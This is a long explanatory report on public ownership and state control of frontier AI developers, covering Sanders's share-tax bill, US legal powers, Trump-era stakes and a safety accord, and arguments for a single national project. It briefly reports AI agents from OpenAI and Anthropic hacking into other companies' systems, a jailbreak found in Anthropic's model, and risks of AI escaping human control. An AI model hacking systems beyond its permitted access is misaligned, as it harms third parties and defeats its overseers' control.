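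Shares are also less convenient than cash for paying people. Senator Sanders estimates that his fund would start with $7 trillion of stock, and his bill would pay out 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per American. Wilkins and Tucker expect dividends to bring in only tens of billions a year, and Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies do not usually pay them. Most of the money would therefore have to come from selling shares. If the fund sold 5% of its holding every year, a 50% stake would fall to about 30% in ten years and 18% in twenty, whatever happened to the price. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could regularly sell shares from such a large stake without losing influence, and could also borrow against them. This may work for some years, but a fund that relies on sales eventually gives up the votes on which the democratic argument depends.

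A state that wants only the financial return could take a stake without voting rights. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests small stakes of this kind in companies that benefit from public compute, contracts or energy. A separate fund would hold them, outside the control of the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He worries that a government which is shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once will go easy on the company. He also expects developers to welcome a small public stake as political insurance, since giving up a few per cent may cost them less than strict regulation. Nathan Sanders and Schneier also suspect this is why AI billionaires are open to the idea.

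The premise about collective knowledge is weaker than the one about lost wages. If developers took people's work without paying, they may owe compensation, but licence fees or a levy could provide it just as well as shares could. The premise would also justify paying people outside the United States. Senator Sanders says that wealth built on the knowledge of humanity must benefit humanity, yet his fund would pay Americans and give nothing to a novelist in Lagos whose books helped train a model.

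Some socialists reject the bargain altogether. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) describes AI as a way to make workers' knowledge cheaper so that employers can pay them less, and argues that a new owner would not change this. This objection is especially strong against a fund that pays dividends, because if AI companies profit by helping employers cut wages, citizens' payments would depend on how well the companies do it. Supporters of the fund would say that the cuts are coming anyway and that workers should at least get something back.

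### If investors walk away

The rescue argument applies only if the leading developers fail as businesses. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think this is quite possible. Frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, when better ones appear. Rival models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-weight developers give away models that are only a few months behind. A company can therefore be very useful to the public and still never repay its investors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had failed by early December 2026, but Schneier and Sanders want the United States to be ready to take them over if they do.

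Their plan would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, the kind of public institution that has produced advances in nuclear power and spaceflight, and Congress would supervise it. The data-centre operations would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Investors and executives would get no generous payout, and researchers would earn civil service salaries or leave. The public laboratories would train only on properly licensed data, take no advertising money, and work on making AI useful instead of racing to build AGI.

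In June the same two writers had argued against the government taking half of the companies' stock. They objected that a government sharing in a private business's profits would want those profits to grow. This is consistent with their August position, because a national laboratory has no share price to protect. In August they were also writing about companies that investors had already rejected, whose owners would have much less to lose.

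Others expect the government to pay for a rescue in any case and want it to get control in return. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Dustin Guastella, warns of a bubble whose collapse could bring down the whole economy. Guastella wants any public bailout to mean nationalisation, so that the United States does not repeat the mistakes of the 2008 banking crisis. Ackerman had made a similar proposal in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. He argues that executives who call AI vital to national security have given the government a reason to take over their companies when they ask for money. However, the government could also decline to save the companies at all.

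Whether a government needs to own a failing AI company to rescue it depends on what the public would lose if the company collapsed. Hospitals and ministries that rely on its model would have their service interrupted, and contracts can deal with much of that in advance. Kalash proposes that governments which support AI companies require them to keep critical public services running, and have a third party hold essential model infrastructure and safety documents in case the company fails. He rules out any automatic bailout. A government could also let the company go bankrupt and buy the model's weights, which would keep the current model running but produce no successor.

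The state would need the researchers to build successor models. The plan also assumes that rival models are nearly interchangeable and that free ones lag by only a few months. If so, the public would lose little if one developer failed. Schneier and Sanders reply that the value lies in the companies' talented scientists and engineers. But they would also cut their pay to civil service levels, and they accept that some would leave for any private laboratories that survived. The state would be left with the weights, the staff who chose to stay and a bill for rented compute. The case for a takeover is much stronger if the whole industry fails at once, because the researchers would then have fewer places to go and no other company would be ready to take over the work.

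## By what means could a government take control, and how far has the United States gone?

To take control of OpenAI or Anthropic, the US government would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as war production, chipmaking and arms exports. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke surveyed the options in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), an early report for the research group Convergence Analysis. They thought a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic for an industry with so much private money in it. They expected the government to add policy measures one by one as its security worries grew, until regulation and nationalisation became hard to tell apart, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

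### Ordering, seizing and buying

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest of these powers. Title I lets the government put its own orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities where this serves national defence, which the Act defines widely enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The Pentagon could use Title I to have its order for a model filled before other customers' orders, or officials could make a cloud company move computing power from commercial customers to a government project. The Act protects the company from lawsuits by those customers.

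It is less clear that the Act can make a company build something new. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. A developer ordered to supply a model without safeguards could say that it makes no such product, but the department can override a refusal, and the dispute would probably end in court. The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. None of these powers gives the government shares or a seat on the board. The Act does help officials find out what companies are doing. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, but President Trump cancelled the executive order in January 2025.

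The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had set the main limit on seizing companies by presidential order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures at the time, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions.

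Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when Congress had opposed it. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who took over Anthropic by decree today could at best rely on Congress's silence. One narrow seizure power from that period survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. The power covers "articles or materials", and a developer would surely argue that access to an AI model is neither.

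*Youngstown* does not stop Congress from passing a law to nationalise a developer, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation. Courts normally set this at market value on the day of the taking. They generally disregard losses that the planned taking itself causes, so officials could not lower the price by announcing a seizure in advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites reports from September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion and that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. By comparison, the whole CHIPS Act programme of 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, cost about $53 billion.

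The government could try to save money by taking only a copy of the weights. It would probably still owe compensation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets, and weights are valuable largely because they are secret. The amount a court would award is hard to guess when the company keeps the original.

### Terms for contractors and exporters

Contracts avoid the constitutional difficulties because the company agrees to them. A government department can require security clearances for staff, inspections of the data centre or permission for particular military uses without a new law. But the company can refuse the contract, and a developer that earns most of its money from private customers can afford to refuse more easily than an arms manufacturer. There are also legal limits on the conditions the government can attach to its money. In 2013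 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not require organisations receiving AIDS funding to adopt its policy against prostitution as their own. However, the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in early 2026 showed that a company that refuses terms can lose more than the contract.

Export licences leave a company less choice, because it can avoid needing one only by giving up foreign customers. But export law gives the Commerce Department no power over what Americans may buy at home or what the company trains next, even though the June 2026 directive ended up cutting off Americans too.

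The government can also use licences to bargain. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for permission to sell them there. The government could obtain shares in the same way. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) predicts that somebody will eventually sue if Trump regularly makes companies hand over stock to get contracts, permits or licences. But he thinks the government could avoid court for a long time by choosing its cases carefully.

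### Shares by agreement

Harrell, a lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, finds that almost no statute expressly lets the government take shares as part of a grant, contract or regulatory decision, but several are vague enough to allow it if the company consents. The main precedent is the stake of nearly 10% that the government took in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, in August 2025. According to TechSpot, the government converted $11.1 billion of CHIPS Act funding into shares and received no seats on the board. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), "We should get an equity stake for our money".

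Harrell reports that, in return for the shares, the Commerce Department paid Intel its grant money sooner and released it from most of the grant's obligations. Congress had meant the money to pay for chip factories, and the government accepted shares in place of a firm commitment to build them. Harrell thinks the deal probably complies with the letter of the CHIPS Act but goes against its spirit.

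Other deals have used different laws. The Defense Department agreed to take 15% of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, apparently under Title III of the Defense Production Act. Title III lets the president pay for new production capacity "without regard to the limitations of existing law", although Congress still has to supply the money. The government got its golden share in US Steel under section 721 of the same Act, which covers foreign takeovers. Washington made the share a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 announced equity deals.

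These methods do not transfer easily to frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no CHIPS Act grants to convert, a section 721 review requires a foreign buyer or investor, and Title III requires money from Congress. A controlling stake would be harder still to acquire. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 lets an agency acquire a corporation "to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises it, and Harrell notes that government lawyers have read this as a possible bar to controlling stakes. The Supreme Court has also ruled in recent years that officials need clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance, and buying OpenAI would be such a decision. But a court can enforce these limits only if somebody sues. A company that has agreed to the deal probably will not, and Harrell expects competitors and shareholders who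 sue to face procedural hurdles.

The government needs no funding if a developer offers its shares for nothing, and this is roughly what happened next. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). *Trump* (Axios, 2026) quotes him calling the idea "a beautiful thing" and says that Sam Altman had been promoting it to the administration for a year. Industry supporters had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) describes his motive as profit, in contrast to Senator Sanders's populism. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. The term usually means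 giving people a share of the assets at the start instead of taxing the owners later.

In early July, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the company could hand over a stake worth about $70 billion at the September valuation. That is more than six times the funding that went into the Intel stake, though the other owners would still hold 95% of OpenAI. Some of Trump's usual allies disliked the idea even at this size. In NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the government choosing "preferred companies".

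### Sanders's bill for half the stock

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would not need the companies' consent, because it is an excise tax that they would pay in shares. It applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI business, which includes developing or selling models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, large AI data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. Nvidia and the big cloud companies would therefore have to pay as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company like Google, which also sells advertising, would have 90 days to separate its AI business from everything else, a very short time for a company of that size. The tax would then fall on the AI business alone.

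Each company would issue new shares to the US Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total, which means issuing as many shares as already exist. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. For example, a company worth $500 billion with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion. If investors still valued the company at $500 billion, the price of each share would fall from $500 to $250.

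| Holder | Shares (millions) | Ownership before | Ownership after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100 | 10% | 5% | $50bn | $25bn |
| Employees | 200 | 20% | 10% | $100bn | $50bn |
| Outside investors | 700 | 70% | 35% | $350bn | $175bn |
| Public fund | 0, then 1,000 | 0% | 50% | $0 | $250bn |

By comparison, a company of this size would need to issue only about 53 million new shares to give the government a 5% stake.

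Many technology founders keep control through a special class of shares with extra votes, so the bill takes half of each class. If a founder's 100 million shares carry ten votes each and the other 900 million shares carry one, the founder starts with 1,000 million of the 1,900 million votes, or 53%. After the tax, the fund holds 1,900 million of the 3,800 million votes, and the founder's portion falls to 26%.

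Sanders calls it a one-time tax, but the text also taxes shares that a company issues later, including those it gives to employees. If the company in the example sold another 100 million shares, it would have to give the fund 100 million more for free. The original private owners would then hold 45.5% of the company, instead of 47.6% without the extra tax, so raising money or paying staff in stock would dilute them nearly twice as much as usual. The extra tax keeps the fund's stake at half, but it makes growth more expensive for companies that need a lot of capital. The penalty for underpaying raises the rate from 50% to 60%, which in the example would give the Treasury 1,500 million shares and a majority.

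Even with exactly half the votes, the fund could do more than veto decisions. It would still need other shareholders' votes to approve a merger or change the company's charter, but it would nearly always win contested board elections if it always voted its shares. The candidates with the most votes usually win these elections, and some shareholders never vote. The bill instructs the fund's managers to elect as many directors as their shares allow, so the government could end up with most of the board, more than the equal representation Sanders has described.

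A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. No more than four could belong to the same party. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, calls the lists of candidates bipartisan, but under the bill they come from the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, both Republicans when he introduced it. The commission's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and other shareholders could not sue them for putting these aims ahead of profit.

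The bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete, which could work against Sanders's own purposes. He says the public must be able to slow AI down, and the obvious way to do that would be to have all the leading developers delay their next models together. A company could argue that the bill forbids this kind of coordination.

The yearly 5% payout is also less certain than the transfer of shares. Congress would have to approve the money each time, and could spend it on services such as health care and housing instead of direct payments. The text says that no payment shall require the fund to sell its shares, although sales would probably have to supply most of the cash. If the companies' value fell, the fund would bear half of the shareholders' losses, contrary to the claim by Sanders's office that the companies, not the federal government,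 would bear them. The public would, however, have paid nothing for its half.

Calling the transfer a tax would spare the government from buying the shares, which, at the $7 trillion that Sanders's office gives as the fund's value, would cost roughly as much as the federal government spends in a year. The companies would probably argue that a compulsory transfer of half their stock is really a taking. Courts usually give Congress wide freedom over taxes, but a tax of this kind would be new, so the outcome is hard to predict. The dispute may never reach court, since Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

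### Early access and a one-page accord

The administration's policy has relied on the companies' cooperation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

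The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. The June 2026 directive, which followed ten days later, is legally compatible with the order because the Commerce Department relied on export law, not the order. But after the directive, a developer deciding whether to offer the government early access had reason to consider what might happen if it refused. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), had already described the framework as voluntary in form but noted how much machinery it created. Outsiders have had trouble judging how voluntary the framework is in practice. On 9 September, the advocacy group ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the White House to publish it.

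By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

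Basu reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. The companies also promised to work on keeping their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

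The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after the companies met its AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined any models.

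### Where this leaves the United States

In December 2026 the United States is in an early stage of soft nationalisation. Federal officials have much more influence over when and to whom a company releases a model than over what it trains. They have a route to early access and, since the June 2026 directive, a precedent for export licences. The accord adds pressure for audits but no legal duty to carry them out. The federal government now owns shares in suppliers such as Intel, but the stakes in frontier developers discussed in the summer were far too small to give it control.

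A president could already go further by using the Defense Production Act to make developers put government orders first, but taking a majority of a developer's shares would almost certainly require Congress. This makes Cheng and Katzke's prediction of gradual, overlapping controls look more accurate so far than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AI project by 2027 or 2028, although his deadline has not passed.

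Another serious accident is the most obvious thing that could change this. The hacking incidents led to the accord within months, and Basu notes that its text refers to future "laws or regulations", so the companies have already accepted that stricter rules might follow. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that the voluntary testing framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Officials could build on the existing classified tests and procedure for early access. Cheng and Katzke expect rivalry with other countries to have the same effect.

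Financial trouble would lead more directly to public ownership. Intel gave the government shares when it was behind on its factories and at risk of having to return grant money, and the government took stakes in banks and General Motors when it rescued them in 2008–09. A developer that could no longer pay for its data centres would be in a similarly weak position. Congress had approved the programme used for the 2008–09 rescues, however, and the government later sold its shares. Harrell worries that the newer stakes have neither an end date nor clear approval from Congress. He suggests that Congress could use its spending bills to forbid agencies to acquire shares unless a law specifically allows it, which would block a deal like Intel's before the government tried one with an AI company.

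## Would state ownership make AI safer or better run?

Most safety arguments for nationalisation are arguments for merging the leading developers into one project, which a government could do without owning them. A merger would end the race between American companies but might intensify the one with China. Ownership mostly affects how well the companies perform and how strictly officials police them.

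### One project or several

Competition gives developers a reason to weaken their own safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead. A single state project could decide which dangerous capabilities would stop a training run, and no domestic competitor could profit from the stop. Under the paper's design, any technician could halt a run through one designated officer, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before each new stage of development, the technical teams would have to convince a board of outside experts that it was safe to continue.

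Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to create such a project. He concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A project that followed these rules would therefore probably have to pause, which would be hard for a government that founded it to beat China.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives reasons to doubt that a single project would be safer. Regulation could restrain separate companies too, and competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 directive, for example, was found in Anthropic's model by Amazon's researchers. Fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose a single project's mistakes.

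A merger could also extend the US lead over China by pooling the companies' compute. If the lead grew from six months to twelve, for example, the project could pause for nine months and still finish first. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that China might pool its own resources in response, and that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow American progress.

The gain in security is more plausible. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs, but only the top two are meant to stop hostile states. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would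 do more to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so.

Concentration also creates what *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls "brittle single points of failure", where one cyberattack or bad decision could stop everything. But having several developers does not protect against a catastrophe that a single uncontrolled system could cause. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of such a system. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%. A single project would be safer if its own risk was below that figure, which is more than four times the risk of any one developer. In reality, developers use similar methods, so their risks are not independent and the advantage of a merger is smaller.

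Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They also put the risk of AI escaping human control below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers loss of control the default outcome and still opposes a national project. It rates the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under a national project and high in today's lightly regulated market. It rates the risks of war and authoritarian rule as high under a project and medium in the market, and the risk of loss of control as high in both. If these judgements are right, a national project would reduce misuse but make war and authoritarian rule more likely, and the worst risk, loss of control, would remain high.

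A government that mainly wants to be able to slow AI down may not need a merger. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments can preserve this ability at relatively small cost if they act before chips spread further and training methods improve. He recommends acting early because it may become too late without anyone noticing.

### How China might respond

A state project might also provoke the conflict it was supposed to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. On those assumptions, China would be unlikely to wait for an American project to finish. If its spies could steal the research, the United States would lose its lead. Better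 security would make theft less likely, but it would give China more reason to attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike.

The United States could escape this dilemma if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the project's size would make that hard to do from anyone watching chip supplies and electricity use. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for the Americans to spend time on safety.

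Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off holding back, provided each could trust the other. In their illustrative numbers, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, about 11%.

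The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, *p* would have to be above 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think even the winner would risk war, an uncontrollable system and the end of its own democracy. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who thinks a careful democracy could manage these risks, would choose a much higher one.

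A publicly announced American project would give Beijing a reason to lower its estimate of *p*. China has so far steered private developers instead of taking them over. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, an American national project could start the race. They add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so each side could misjudge the other's strength and go to war expecting to win.

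This argument counts against a crash programme for military dominance, but much less against public shareholdings, since China has little reason to fear a fund that pays dividends to Americans. A private developer close to superintelligence would also alarm China, especially if the Pentagon was its customer. State control might help with an arms-control agreement, because a government with only one project to stop could more easily keep its promise.

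Belfield proposes sharing the project with allies, as a partnership between the United States, other democracies and the leading companies. He ranks it against the alternatives, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private companies | US national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
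| Avoids an arms race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield reasons that Washington would find it hard to plan a surprise attack if it had to bring allies and companies along, and that China would know this. But he also expects the United States to consult the others and make the final decisions itself, leaving them with little power except to leave. That is a weak check, and the June 2026 directive has probably made allies warier of depending on American goodwill. His closest model, the F-35 fighter programme, shows that allies will pay for limited access to an American-led technology, though he acknowledges that it is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

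### The Manhattan Project and what followed

People usually cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a government can build a dangerous technology quickly. It cost about $2 billion at the time and produced a bomb within three years of the US Army taking charge in 1942. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* puts its peak annual cost at about half a per cent of GDP, similar to that of the Apollo moon programme. The same share today would be roughly $150 billion a year, about a tenth of OpenAI's reported value in September 2026.

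The Manhattan Project is less encouraging as a model of caution. According to Belfield, officials kept its funding secret from Congress and even from the vice president. It began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, but continued after Allied intelligence found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Others petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the four physicists who advised the government's committee on atomic policy were not full members of it. The project also failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, whose spies included the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

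Frontier AI resembles the atomic bomb in its cost, its military importance and the fear that a rival will get ahead. But unlike nuclear technology, AI did not begin under state control, and a spy can copy a model's weights as a file, which was not possible with a finished bomb.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the programme after the war, is a better guide to what happens when one agency both promotes and regulates a technology. Congress created the commission in 1946. A 1954 law ended the government's monopoly on technical data and opened nuclear power to private companies. The law left the commission with three jobs, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists as making weapons, promoting civilian nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep people safe without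 rules strict enough to hold back the new industry. In the 1960s critics increasingly accused it of being too lenient on reactor safety and radiation. Congress split it up in 1974, giving safety regulation to one new agency and research and weapons to another (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

The government was an even worse regulator of its own factories. It made plutonium for weapons at Hanford in Washington State, where it supervised waste disposal poorly for decades. The Energy Department expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars cleaning up the resulting contamination.

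A government that owned AI companies would have the same conflict of interest, plus a financial one. If Sanders's fund held $7 trillion of AI stock, a safety order that cut share prices by 10% would cost it $700 billion.

Separating the regulator from the owner, as Congress did in 1974, would help, but a president who wanted the share price to rise could pressure both. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the safety board legal power to block a training run. The existing board for nuclear weapons plants can only make recommendations, which the Energy Department may reject. The US government would still have some conflict of interest under private ownership, because it already uses frontier models for spying and wants American companies to beat Chinese ones.

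### Airbus and Galileo

Europe used public money to build the aircraft maker Airbus. France and Germany founded it in 1970, Spain and Britain joined later, and the governments supported it with loans that it repaid from sales. Airbus sold few aircraft at first but overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003. However, the World Trade Organization ruled that the loans included illegal subsidies, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. Some of the loans also funded the A380, a giant airliner that Airbus stopped making in 2021 because too few airlines wanted it.

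Galileo, the EU's equivalent of GPS, was supposed to start in 2008, with private companies paying most of the cost of deploying the satellites. The companies could not agree on terms, the plan collapsed in 2007, and the EU paid for the system itself. Initial services started in December 2016. Galileo is now very accurate, but in July 2019 a fault on the ground knocked out its navigation service for about a week. Most users hardly noticed, because their receivers switched to GPS and other systems.

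Airbus is a closer match than Galileo for a company like OpenAI, because it had to win customers from a strong competitor. For the same reason, it is limited evidence about a merger, which would remove the domestic competitors. Aircraft also take many years to design and then sell for decades, so Airbus could survive a slow start, whereas a developer whose models lose their value within months could not. Galileo is more like a national computing service, where a late start may be tolerable and a second supplier is valuable.

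### Performance, capture and staff

In *From State to Market* (2001), a review of research on privatisation, William Megginson and Jeffry Netter concluded that private companies are more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. Some of the difference may exist because governments sold their healthiest companies first. Many of the studies also cover businesses such as telephone networks and manufacturing, which have little in common with a research laboratory. The findings give reason to doubt that a government would run OpenAI more efficiently, but they cannot settle whether it would run the company more carefully, because profitability is a poor measure of safety.

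Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects state control of AI to slow innovation and lead to capture, in which companies sway government decisions in their own favour. He thinks markets discover what works by letting many companies try different things, whereas officials with a stake in AI would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He treats the unprofitable US Steel plant that the Trump administration kept open as a warning, while supporters of public ownership treat it as a success. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether companies should serve aims other than profit.

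One reply is that private AI already depends on the state. Public money supported much of the early research on neural networks and now subsidises chip factories, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. But Anthropic's experience suggests that the leading companies can manage without government customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* reports that Washington excluded it from federal contracts in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Developers depend much more on the cloud companies. Amazon has committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and Microsoft has put about $13 billion into OpenAI. This is a problem for Thierer too, because a market in which a few large companies finance the developers and rent them computers is less open than the one he wants to protect.

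A government that took over a developer would find it harder to keep the employees than the computers. Belfield expects strict state security to damage recruitment and slow research, though he has no survey of researchers to support this. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, answer questions about their finances and sex lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Many government facilities also require citizenship, which would exclude some of the people now building these models. Staff receive much of their pay in shares, so a takeover that made those shares worthless would give them another reason to leave.

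Departures would slow the project, which might please people who think AI is moving too fast but would defeat the purpose of a takeover meant to keep the United States ahead. Researchers who moved abroad would also take their knowledge of training methods with them. Those who stayed would lose the option of protesting by leaving to start a rival, which has mattered in this industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and no law stopped them from competing with it. If the government allowed only one project, researchers with similar doubts would have to rely on its internal complaints procedure.

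## How do authoritarian governments control their AI developers?

China leaves most of its leading AI developers in private hands. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba is a listed online retailer, and Moonshot AI is a start-up backed by private investors. The government controls them through permits, inspections, small shareholdings, access to chips, and limits on what and who may leave the country. In Russia and the United Arab Emirates, the main developers belong to the state or to people close to it. Ownership matters less in these three countries than it would in the United States, because a company in China, Russia or the Emirates has little chance of refusing a government order.

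### Permission to launch

China's basic rules for chatbots and similar services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithm if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

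A technical document published in 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out how companies should test their own models. The company puts at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs a bank of questions that the model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system and history. When tested on samples from these banks, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. A company therefore cannot pass by having its model refuse every political question, and has to train it to give answers that officials will accept.

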